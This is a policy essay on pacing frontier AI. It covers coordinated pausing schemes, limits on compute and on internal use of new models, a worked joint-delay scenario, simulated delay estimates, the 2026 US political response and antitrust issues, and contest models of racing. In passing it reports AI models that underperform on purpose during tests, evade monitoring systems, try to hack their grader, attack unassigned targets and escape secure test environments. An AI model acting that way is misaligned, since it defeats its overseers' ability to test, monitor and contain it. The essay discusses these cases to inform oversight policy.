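But a shared test can also lead labs to compete for the best score. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 model, tuned for conversation, in a public ranking where people vote for the better of two answers. It came second, but the version Meta released ranked far lower.

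Tests of dangerous capabilities could encourage labs to chase high scores, because a high score for hacking would worry CAISI but help sell the model to cybersecurity firms. CAISI could discourage this by keeping the questions secret and announcing only whether a model's safeguards were adequate.

If a high score leads to a delay, a lab will want a low one. *How to pace the US frontier*, a paper by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggests two ways to detect a model that is underperforming on purpose. Testers can train the model further on the tested tasks, which should bring out hidden abilities. They can also have AI auditors search the lab's research records for signs that the lab trained the model to do badly.

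### Coordinated pausing

Testing slows the labs only if a bad result has consequences. Felstead examined a scheme from Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), in which one lab's failed test leads that lab and the others to pause related work. The labs then study the dangerous capability, develop safeguards, and resume only when the safeguards meet agreed thresholds.

The scheme comes in four versions:

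- **Voluntary pausing:** each lab decides for itself, and only public pressure makes it stop.
- **A pausing agreement:** the labs promise each other in advance that they will pause under stated conditions.
- **A mutual auditor:** one auditor tests every lab's models, and all the labs agree to pause if any model fails.
- **Pausing requirements:** the law obliges labs to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

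Public pressure does little about a model the public doesn't know exists. A pausing agreement can cover unreleased models, but it requires each lab to admit its failures to its competitors. A mutual auditor sees every lab's results and passes on only what the others need, much as a broker would. Of these four approaches, only a legal requirement binds a lab that refuses to join.

If labs choose their own tests, they will be tempted to choose easy ones, since failing means stopping. In any version of the agreement, someone else should choose and run the tests.

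### Amodei's five principles

In his November essay Amodei set out five principles for a federal law covering companies at or near the frontier:

1. A lab must assess the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, and must disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties must test frontier models, and the government can block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
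3. Every frontier lab must admit embedded evaluators.
4. A lab must wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
5. A lab may not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

Amodei's June proposal focused on deployment. The November version also covers training and internal use, so a lab could no longer comply simply by not releasing a dangerous model. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to stay liable for harm even if they comply with the proposed law. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and endorses these passages.

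The fourth principle is the speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei does not object to labs using AI to filter data and speed up calculations, as they have for years. But he thinks AI may soon be able to run the whole development process without people, and that no company should let it. The waiting period is meant to keep labs well short of that point. It would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it substantially.

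Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, likes the waiting period but disagrees with the fifth principle. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power that labs use for AI research. In the summer the group thought limits on assessed risk would be the best system if a government could run them well, but by December it was arguing that they were the wrong way to pace AI for now.

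### What to limit

The proposals contain much more detail on what to limit than on how to punish a lab that cheats, so most of the penalties in this table are only plausible candidates.

| Limit on | Trigger | Who verifies | Penalty | Exit | Likely way round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing power for research** | AI can fully automate coding | Auditors with access to computing records | Large fine, or a smaller research share | Officials relax the cap as measured capability allows | Paying another company to generate training data |
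| **Time between model generations** | A lab is ready to start a new training run | Evaluators who see the cluster's schedule | Later start for the next run | A set date, or safeguards ready | Improving the old model instead |
| **Internal use for AI research** | A model is substantially more capable than the last one cleared | An auditor who records each model | Extra days of waiting | A fixed wait, plus a passed test | Labeling capabilities research as safety work |
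| **Release** | A model passes a computing threshold | CAISI or a licensed tester | Order blocking or reversing release | A passed test | Using the model internally |
| **Assessed risk** | Estimated risk exceeds a limit | Several independent assessors | Order to stop the risky activity | The estimate falls | Putting pressure on the assessors |

The AI Futures Project suggests that a lab use at least 70 percent of its computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research that it publishes. A lab with a million chips would then have at most 50,000 left for making its models more capable. Because the research would be published, auditors wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety research. A lab that did capabilities work under that heading would be using its own chips to produce results that every competitor could use.

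The lab could still cheat by stockpiling training data before the cap took effect, or by training on its customers' conversations, which the AI Futures Project would ban. The percentages also let the research budget grow with the company, because a lab that doubled its chips would have 100,000 of them for capabilities work. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would restrict the scale of training itself, though under an agreement led by the United States and China. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that officials approve training runs in advance and collect reports on how data centers are used.

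A minimum time between model generations is easy to check, because a large training run uses an enormous number of chips for weeks. But labs can easily make up for the delay, because their researchers keep finding better methods while they wait.

Limits on internal use most directly address the danger Amodei describes. The AI Futures Project suggests that labs use only models at least nine months old for AI research. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) offers a more detailed design. Before using a model for anything but safety testing, a lab sends an auditor a hash, a short string computed from the model's exact weights, and then waits a set number of days, at first 10 and perhaps eventually 90. Changing even one weight means the hash no longer matches, so the lab can't pass off a strong model as the weak one it registered. But it could use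 a strong model without registering it, so the auditor also needs to see what is running on the lab's computers.

Her design measures each new model against the last one that completed its wait, so a lab can't avoid the wait by making many small improvements that add up. In an emergency, the auditor can release one named model early, for example to counter another model that is already doing damage. She leaves open the penalty for wrongly claiming an exemption.

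Limits on release are the easiest to enforce because everyone can see a release, but they do the least to slow a race inside the labs.

A limit on assessed risk could in principle reward a lab for making its models safer as well as for slowing down. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a limit that allows each of three labs an average risk of 1 percent a month of causing an irreversible AI takeover. Over 17 months, the three labs would together have about a 40 percent chance of causing one, which the group considers an improvement on the 75 percent it assumes for a race at full speed. Aviation regulators, by comparison, allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Nobody can yet measure the risk well enough to tell 1 percent from 3. An official who disliked a company could also pressure the assessors, whereas a cap on computing power treats every lab alike.

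### A joint delay, step by step

Suppose four labs sign a pacing agreement that the law permits. CAISI brokers the agreement and has its own evaluators inside each lab. The agreement covers models that reach a set level on a test of AI research ability. These models must take a second test, which they pass if they evade the lab's monitoring system in no more than 5 percent of trials.

If any model fails the monitoring test, a delay applies to every lab. A lab's first model at that level can't do capabilities research until 60 days after the lab registers it, and then only if it passes the monitoring test. The labs can still sell their existing products and do safety work. Once a week, CAISI tells all four labs whether everyone is complying.

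| What happens | What CAISI tells the lab concerned | What CAISI tells the others |
|---|---|---|
| **Day 0:** Lab A registers a new model, which evades the monitor in 8 of 100 trials | The full result | Nothing |
| **Day 4:** In a larger test, it evades the monitor in 36 of 400 trials | The model has failed and can't do capabilities research before Day 60 | A model has failed, how it evaded the monitor, and that the delay now applies to everyone |
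| **Day 10:** Lab B registers a model, which also fails | The full result, and an earliest date of Day 70 | Everyone is complying |
| **Day 35:** Lab A builds a better monitor and agrees to share it | The monitor works | How to build the monitor |
| **Day 40:** Lab C registers a model, which passes with the new monitor | It has passed, with an earliest date of Day 100 | Everyone is complying |
| **Day 60:** Lab A's model passes | It may start capabilities research | Everyone is complying |
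| **Days 70 and 100:** Labs B and C finish their waits, and B's model passes | Each may start | Everyone is complying |

The second test on Day 4 matters because CAISI shouldn't stop four companies over bad luck in a small sample. A model that evades the monitor exactly 5 percent of the time has about a one-in-eight chance of evading it at least 8 times in 100 trials, but less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of evading it at least 36 times in 400.

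The notice on Day 4 unavoidably reveals that some lab has reached the research level. The other labs don't learn which one or what it scored, though one with good informal contacts might guess. They need the description of the failure to check their own models for the same fault.

Each lab waits its own 60 days, so Lab A keeps its 40-day lead over Lab C. If the delay ended for everyone on Day 60, Lab C would wait only 20 days and Lab A would lose its whole lead, so Lab A would probably refuse to sign. But separate delays still give every lab a reason to hurry, since a lab that reaches the level a week earlier may also finish waiting a week earlier. A common end date would remove that incentive for any lab expecting to reach the level during the delay. The broker therefore has to choose between keeping the leader in the agreement and giving the labs behind it less reason to hurry.

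Lab A might never find a better monitor. If the delay expires automatically, the lab can simply wait without fixing anything, but if it has no end date, a cautious tester could stop a company indefinitely. One compromise is to let the delay continue past Day 120 only if an official renews it each month and gives the lab written reasons that it can appeal.

The agreement also needs a penalty large enough to deter cheating. Suppose Lab C secretly uses its model for research for five days during the wait. If each day of cheating adds three days to the wait, the lab loses 15 days if caught. With an even chance of being caught, it expects to lose 7.5 days for the 5 it gains. CAISI would also have to tell the other labs that a lab had broken the terms and been penalized. If it kept quiet and the news leaked, the labs wouldn't believe the next weekly notice.

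### How much time would this buy?

Anthropic has tried two of these limits on its own. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to at least January. No incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic wants the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and will extend the delay if progress is too slow. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

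Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security researchers can use the model immediately. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may get longer.

The two limits have very different effects in the AI Futures Project's simulation of AI progress. Lifland reports that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same simulation to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence.

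| Policy | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **14-day wait for every new model** | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| **60- to 90-day wait for every new model** | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60) |

The simulation starts from how much AI already speeds up programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates how quickly the extra speed doubles and extends the trend. For example, if AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, doubling the extra 0.5 twice makes them 3 times as fast. The forecasters use this trend to estimate how much "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) a lab needs to automate coding completely. In the simulation, better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. The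 forecasters estimate a policy's effect by comparing when AI reaches each milestone with and without the policy. They are unsure of many of the inputs, so each result is a median from a wide range.

A six-week pause delays progress by only a few days because research continues while the training run is stopped. Anthropic's researchers keep using their existing models and find better methods, so a run that starts in January can be more efficient than one that started in November. As a rough check, suppose the missing model would have made research 6 percent faster. Going without it for 42 days would then delay progress by about two and a half days.

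A 14-day wait has more effect because it applies to every new model, so the lab is always doing research with slightly older AI. The effect grows as each generation speeds up research more than the last. That acceleration may already be under way. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI.

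These figures probably overstate the effect of waiting periods. Lifland assumes that the 60- to 90-day rule begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, whereas Amodei's proposal covers only significantly more capable models. Even 126 days would be far less than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped pacing would provide. The two sets of estimates also come from the same simulation, so one doesn't confirm the other.

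A rule that slows labs down can delay a dangerous capability for longer if every lab follows it. Suppose Lab A would develop the capability on Day 300 and Lab B on Day 330, and the rule delays any lab that follows it by 60 days. If only Lab A follows the rule, Lab B develops the capability first, on Day 330. The world gains 30 days and Lab A loses its lead. If both labs follow it, the world gains 60 days and Lab A keeps its lead.

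If a rule causes a delay of only two and a half days, Lab A arrives first whether or not Lab B takes part. A six-week training delay by every American lab would therefore still give the world only a few extra days if the labs all kept doing research in the meantime.

The main benefit of a joint delay is that labs can accept a longer or stricter one than they could alone. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security safeguards to reach the internet. But the day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models. A lab in that position can't safely give up its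 best research model for 90 days unless its rivals do the same. If a broker could get every lab to agree to one thing, limiting the use of new models for AI research would gain far more time than moving the dates of training runs.

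## What happened when American labs asked Washington to help them slow down?

Someone has to organize a limit on internal use that covers every lab. In September 2026, several labs called for a slowdown that would need the government's help. Less than three weeks later, the president brought their leaders together, and they signed an agreement that did not limit speed.

### The request

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday, September 12. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Two things changed his mind. Since roughly the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors. Then, in the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody told them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading them. He worried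 that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Amodei's plan had three steps. Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators immediately, whatever its rivals did. Labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law was an obstacle. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Of these, the second step needs a broker. Amodei thought a coordinated slowdown could preserve the American lead over China, so he was not asking Washington to give up the race.

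Sam Altman of OpenAI replied within hours that he agreed and that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Grech (2026) quotes both replies in *Dario Is Right*, and Garekar (2026) counts Google's AI leaders among the supporters in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Cheng (2026) describes this as a rare moment of agreement among the major labs on something critical in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*.

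Endorsing a joint slowdown doesn't show that a chief executive wants one, though. An executive who expects the government to refuse will also endorse it, to look responsible in the meantime. Altman would have to give something up if he kept his promise to admit evaluators, but Musk's three words committed him to nothing. Grech noted that by September 17 neither man had defended the idea again since the president attacked it.

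The two leading labs also disagreed about the law. Amodei wrote that labs would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on pace, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Altman was right if he meant slowing down alone or sharing safety research, but the joint delays Amodei had in mind carry the legal risk.

### The answer

In early August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described the White House working with AI companies on secret safety measures, while the companies offered ideas to keep their federal contracts. A government that buys from every lab has some leverage over them, even without a new law.

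On September 13, reporters asked President Trump about Amodei's proposal. He said there could be guardrails but named none, and he blamed the warnings on "negative forces" raising "things that won't happen." He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins." *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) also reports that he thought winning would help deal with the risks. The next day he called attempts to limit AI a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail needed was a strong and smart president, according to The Irish Times' *Donald Trump says attempts to limit artificial intelligence* (2026).

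On September 15, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, but Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, called his remarks the first public sign of how the administration viewed the request. Law360 summarized the administration's view in the title *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business slang, a moat is whatever keeps competitors away from a profitable company.

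On the same day, two Republican senators rejected the idea at a hearing of the Judiciary Committee, which normally handles antitrust law. Josh Hawley of Missouri said he would never consent to letting three or four of the most powerful companies in history "collude together." Ted Cruz of Texas told the labs, "if you're about to destroy the world, how about, don't." This account comes from a Politico report reposted in Mark's *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* (2026). Because there are several labs, one that followed Cruz's advice would leave the others to carry on, which is why the labs were asking for help.

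### The exemption in Congress

Senators had been working on an antitrust exemption long before the essay. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that earlier in 2026 they had secured a narrow one for AI companies in the annual defense policy bill. Congress passes a defense bill almost every year, so members like to attach measures that might not pass on their own. But a clause that looks technical in June can look very different in September, after a famous chief executive publicly asks for something similar. Law360 describes the companies as seeking a "broad" exemption to coordinate a slowdown, whereas the senators' version was supposed to be narrow.

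Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, was also negotiating a wider safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on September 29 that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said he wanted to go ahead, but that the committee could no longer act before the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January.

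### Buist v. Anthropic

The lawsuit by paying subscribers, *Buist v. Anthropic*, came six days after the essay. Four users filed it on September 18 in the federal court for the Northern District of California as a proposed class action, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers*. They say the companies illegally agreed to slow AI down and so made their subscriptions less valuable. (SpaceXAI is Musk's AI company, also known as xAI.)

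The plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark about needing a waiver and Altman's about not waiting for one. Together, the two remarks look bad because one competitor admits that the plan is legally risky and another says he will go ahead anyway.

Proving an agreement is harder. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), phone and internet customers accused the regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court held that the customers could not begin the expensive stage of collecting evidence, because each company might have stayed out for its own reasons. The AI labs can likewise say that each of them independently fears the technology. Altman also agreed that the industry should slow down, but he did not promise Amodei that OpenAI would do so. The subscribers must also show that they lost something,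 which may be difficult because OpenAI announced a large set of new products eleven days after they sued.

Later events may help the plaintiffs a little. OpenAI's training pauses in September and Anthropic's delay in November are lawful if each company decided alone, but a plaintiff could argue that the companies were carrying out the agreement. A lab's lawyers therefore have a reason to object to cautious steps that look coordinated, and to executives praising a rival's caution on social media.

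The plaintiffs say they don't object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency to regulate AI, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The labs could therefore still ask the government to order a slowdown, though the president had just rejected that option.

### The White House Accord

Trump had dinner with Amodei on Sunday, September 27, but still opposed a slowdown afterwards, again because strict rules might let China overtake the United States, according to Kitson's *Trump meets Anthropic CEO amid calls to slow down AI development* (2026). Two days later, he brought industry leaders to the White House to sign the Accord on Super Intelligence, which used his new official name for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI signed, as did Nvidia, which sells the chips the others use.

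*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as one page long and deliberately light. The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing," including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing."

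Set against the first two steps of Amodei's plan, the result was this:

| What Amodei proposed | What Washington had offered by September 29 |
|---|---|
| **Evaluators with access like an employee's** | A voluntary pledge to use outside evaluators |
| **Common safety standards** | One set of voluntary commitments, signed by six companies |
| **Limits on the rate of progress** | None |
| **Government support where the law prevents coordination** | Public opposition from the president and the FTC chairman |

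Amodei signed and told reporters that the accord was "a start." David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated it as the solution and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, dismissed it, calling self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" and urging Congress to act, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

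Khan's criticism is fair as far as the race is concerned, because the labs have not promised to slow down. In the prisoner's dilemma described at the start, a lab gains 2 by rushing while its rival is careful. If a chief executive had promised to slow down and valued keeping his word at more than 2, that moral obligation could outweigh the gain. If all the labs had made the promise, the evaluators could reassure each one that the others were keeping it, which might be enough in a stag hunt.

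The White House convened the labs easily. It got six rival companies to sign the accord 17 days after Amodei's essay was published. The administration could probably have at least proposed a modest delay to them while its lawyers worked on the antitrust problem, but it didn't want one.

### Cartels, China and the courts

The officials who said no had different worries. Ferguson was worried about a cartel. In August he had called competition among developers of large language models "pretty ferocious" and said that the bigger competitive risks lay in chips, power and construction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). From that point of view, a pacing agreement would damage the part of the industry that works best. But someone who fears only a cartel could accept slower AI if the law imposed the delay or a government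 official chaired the talks.

Trump's reason, that whoever wins AI wins everything, also rules out supervised delays, however good the supervision, because any delay could lose the race. This reason matters most for how a government would use confidential reports, because an official who shares it would read them to find out which lab was falling behind and how to speed it up.

Trump's position rests on two beliefs, and reports could affect one of them. In the version of the RAND model with two governments and a prize of 20, a government gains 8 by rushing against a careful rival, so it should hold back only if it expects to lose more than 8 from the added danger. Someone who thinks the dangers "won't happen" puts that loss near zero. Test results and incident reports might raise his estimate of the loss, but they can't lower his estimate of the prize. The evidence from September isn't encouraging.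 Trump spoke several weeks after the Hugging Face breach, when his own staff had already written a testing framework in response to such incidents. A private dinner with the industry figure best known for worrying about these dangers did not change his position.

The president was willing to restrain a lab when it suited him. In the same remarks where he called himself the only guardrail, he said his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. Restraint at the president's discretion is a poor substitute for a common rule because it slows one company but not its competitors. It also gives a lab that is out of favor a strong reason to disclose less in its reports.

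A government could also refuse because it thinks the courts already discipline labs enough. Victims can sue a lab for the harm it causes, so the lab has a reason to be careful. Sacks's remark about responsibility suggests a similar view, although accepting responsibility in a one-page accord is very different from paying damages.

Liability works for medium-sized disasters. Basu cites a reported valuation for OpenAI of about $1.4 trillion, so in principle it could pay for an accident that did $500 billion of damage. If the damage were $10 trillion, it could pay 14 percent at most, and in practice much less, because its shares would be worth little after such an accident. A 1 percent chance of that accident represents an expected loss of $100 billion to the world but no more than $14 billion to the company. For the disasters that worry Amodei most, then, liability leaves most of the incentive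 to rush in place. *Buist* adds a legal risk to slowing down, since a lab may now be sued by its subscribers if it arranges with the others not to hurry.

### Is the request a way to keep competitors out?

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the labs' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. In Ferguson's version of the complaint, it is suspicious that the labs want regulation as well as the exemption. A cartel usually fails because an outsider notices its high prices or stale products and enters the market. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agree to hold back their models for a year, a newcomer has a year to catch up and take their customers. Regulation that makes entry expensive keeps newcomers out, so the leaders can use the exemption to limit competition among themselves without losing customers to anyone else.

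The cost of entry doesn't have to be large for this to work. Suppose embedded evaluators, audits and secure computing cost $100 million a year. That is 0.2 percent of revenue for a lab that takes in $50 billion, and 20 percent for one that takes in $500 million. The bigger lab may welcome the expense even if it complains about it.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race to the bottom makes AI more dangerous, and is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine. But Karpf objects to who would be in charge. Anthropic was winning the race. It had just had two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public, with talk of a market worth $30 trillion. The company in front gains the most from a rule that everyone hold their positions, so its chief executive may be more easily convinced by arguments for such a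 rule.

A sincere lab would ask for the same two things as an insincere one. It would want the rules to cover newcomers, because a slowdown that leaves them free to race is useless for safety, and it would want legal protection because the leading labs can't safely negotiate a slowdown without it. An official therefore can't tell from the request alone whether a lab is sincere.

One reply is that the labs are exposed to the danger themselves. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," according to Basu, and Altman said that OpenAI would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions." Late in September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents had again escaped a secure test environment. A lab that pauses in this way loses time against its rivals and gains no exemption.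 Anthropic's six-week delay in November is even better evidence, because a company merely protecting its lead would not normally give part of it away.

Still, exposure to a danger doesn't make a company careful. On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. A lab can also be sincere about the danger and still benefit. The unilateral delays are evidence against the charge that Anthropic invented the danger as a pretext, but they don't answer Karpf's argument, which never relied on that charge.

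The lawyers' reply is to draft the exemption narrowly. The CATS Act would protect only agreements made for the exclusive purpose of reducing a listed set of risks, so labs could not use it to fix prices. One expert on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel thinks an ordinary standard-setting body might deal with safety concerns without any exemption. Neither approach helps newcomers, because the barrier they face comes from the regulation, which Congress would write in a different bill. In that bill, lawmakers would have to exempt small developers until their models become dangerous and tell every company in advance what the tests involve. California has made a start on the first by placing higher duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but the White House's testing framework is secret, so it gives companies little advance notice.

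The best reply is public oversight of the talks. Even Hanley and Rao accept that safety talks can take place under the right structure while they wait for "real leadership" in Washington. A workable structure might follow section 708 of the Defense Production Act, with an official chairing the meetings and a full transcript. Smaller developers and customers could attend the sessions on rules and leave before anyone discussed a particular lab's models. The government could then publish the terms of the agreement and keep only the labs' positions confidential. This would make a disguised cartel much harder to run. But it depends on the official who chairs the meetings, who could use them to speed the labs up or to return a favor to one of them.

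### A government that wanted to slow down

Trump's answer is weak evidence of what a president with other aims would have done, because the White House already had the labs' attention and chose to ask them for something else. Such a president would already have had the labs' endorsements and could have opened section 708 talks the same week. Nobody knows whether the labs would have stood by those endorsements after seeing a draft with dates and penalties, or whether they would have told a broker the truth about their unreleased models, and the administration never asked them.

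A change of president would remove only some of the opposition. Khan and Ferguson were appointed by presidents of different parties and disagree about a great deal, but both distrust arrangements that the big companies make for themselves. Most of the Chamber's experts also opposed an exemption. A Democratic administration that wanted slower AI might well prefer to order it, which would involve much less bargaining. It would also have to face voters and generals who had heard for years that the country that leads in AI will dominate the others.

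California might try to help the labs slow down before Washington does. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court allowed the state to run a program that kept raisins off the market to hold up their price, because Congress had aimed the Sherman Act at private businesses and not at the states. Under later cases, a state must also make clear that it intends to replace competition, and must actively supervise the companies involved. California's experts had already recommended in November that the state be able to cap recursive self-improvement. If the legislature went further and had an agency set and enforce a common waiting period, the labs might get from the state some of the antitrust protection that Washington had refused them.

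Nobody has tried this with anything like AI, and Congress could override it, as the Great American AI Act would override state laws on model development. But California has no army or foreign policy, so its officials can worry less than federal officials about beating China, though they would have to worry more about labs moving to Texas.

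## Does coordination at home create one national competitor that races harder?

A slowdown arranged by California or the federal government would bind only American labs, while foreign labs carried on. A government that had persuaded its own labs to stop racing each other might also want them to race the foreign ones. The labs would then form a single national competitor, which could race harder or less hard than they did as separate companies. A simple economic model shows what the result depends on.

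### Five racers or two

In a Tullock contest, as in a raffle, each competitor's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, and nobody gets their money back. Suppose winning is worth V to a lab. If the lab spends x and its rivals together spend Y, it wins with probability x/(x + Y), so its expected net gain is Vx/(x + Y) − x. Spending one more dollar raises its chance of winning by about Y/(x + Y)². The lab keeps spending until that extra chance is worth exactly a dollar, which happens when VY/(x + Y)² = 1.

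With four domestic labs and one foreign rival, all identical, Y equals 4x. The condition becomes 4V/(25x) = 1, so each lab spends 0.16V and the four domestic labs together spend 0.64V. If the four instead act as one side that still values victory at V, each side faces a single rival, Y equals x, and each side spends 0.25V. Domestic spending falls by more than half because the domestic labs no longer spend money competing with each other for the prize.

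The united side may value victory more than a single lab did. If it values victory at kV and the rival still values it at V, the united side's effort is k²V/(k + 1)², which is k times the rival's effort of kV/(k + 1)².

| | Domestic effort | Foreign effort | Total | Domestic chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Four separate labs** | 0.64V | 0.16V | 0.80V | 80% |
| **United, victory worth V** | 0.25V | 0.25V | 0.50V | 50% |
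| **United, victory worth 2V** | 0.44V | 0.22V | 0.67V | 67% |
| **United, victory worth 4V** | 0.64V | 0.16V | 0.80V | 80% |
| **United, victory worth 4V to both sides** | V | V | 2V | 50% |

The united side spends more than the four separate labs did only if k is above 4, the number of labs that united. With ten labs, k would have to be above 10.

The last column shows why a government might want even a fourfold increase in ambition. Four separate labs give their country an 80 percent chance of beating the foreign rival. A united side that values victory no more than one lab did has only an even chance, and many officials would see that as giving up a lead. To get back to 80 percent, the country has to raise k to 4, and then it races as hard as before. In this model, coordination slows the country's race only if its government accepts a lower chance of winning.

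The rival's stakes may also rise above V. If both sides come to value victory at mV, each spends mV/4. Total effort exceeds the old 0.8V once m is above 1.6, and domestic effort exceeds the old 0.64V once m is above 2.56. So a much smaller rise in the home government's stakes is enough to make the race worse if the rival's stakes rise equally. If the rival's stakes rose to 4V and the home government still wanted an 80 percent chance of winning, it would have to value victory at 16V and spend 2.56V.

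Slowing down can also attract a rival that had stayed out. Suppose a foreign government values victory at only 0.7V. Four domestic labs racing each other spend 0.75V, and against that the first dollar of foreign effort would return about 93 cents, so the foreign government stays out. If the four labs unite and value victory at V, the foreign government enters and spends 0.17V. Total effort still falls, to 0.41V, but there is now a race between states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* judges that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so this case may be relevant. But the paper expects American racing to provoke China, because a state that fears domination will want to win more when its rival tries harder. The Tullock contest leaves out this effect, since each side's value of winning stays the same whatever the other does.

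All these figures illustrate a mechanism. Nobody has measured V for a lab or a government.

### Effort, speed and danger

The four separate labs spend 0.64V in total, but much of it goes to making the same discoveries four times, because they keep their methods secret from each other. The most advanced lab has only its own 0.16V. A single merged project would have 0.25V, or 56 percent more, so the most advanced model would arrive sooner even though total effort falls. If the danger comes mainly from the largest project, a merged side is more dangerous than the separate labs whenever k is above two-thirds, a far easier threshold to pass than 4.

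Suppose instead that the labs agree on a joint limit but stay separate. Each lab then spends 0.0625V of the same 0.25V total, well under half of what it spent before. The labs still duplicate each other's work, and that waste is useful if the goal is to slow the frontier. Two arrangements with the same total effort can therefore have opposite effects on speed.

Pooling secrets would also make progress cheaper. If a united project can make each unit of progress at half a single lab's cost, it behaves as though k had doubled. A government that valued victory only twice as highly as a lab does would then produce as much progress as the four separate labs.

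More progress isn't always more dangerous. Extra chips and skipped safety tests can both improve a lab's chance of winning, but only skipping tests makes an accident more likely at a given capability. A competitor that counts the harm from accidents acts as though progress cost more. Its k is the value it puts on victory, divided by the sum of the cost of progress and the expected harm it counts, on a scale where a single lab's value and cost are both 1. A government that values victory at 4 and halves the cost of progress has a k of 8 if it ignores harm. If it also counts an expected harm of 1.5 per unit of progress, its k is 4 divided by 2, or 2, and it races less hard than the separate labs did. Disagreements about national competitors are mostly about these three quantities.

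The model also assumes that every unit of effort costs the same. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) notes that, under this assumption, competitors use up the same fraction of the prize whatever its size, so a prize four times as large brings four times the spending. In the paper's example, costs rise with the square of effort, and a prize four times as large would bring sixteen times the spending. If the cost of building data centers rises steeply with speed, the last row of the table could understate the waste.

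### Would the labs unite without a push?

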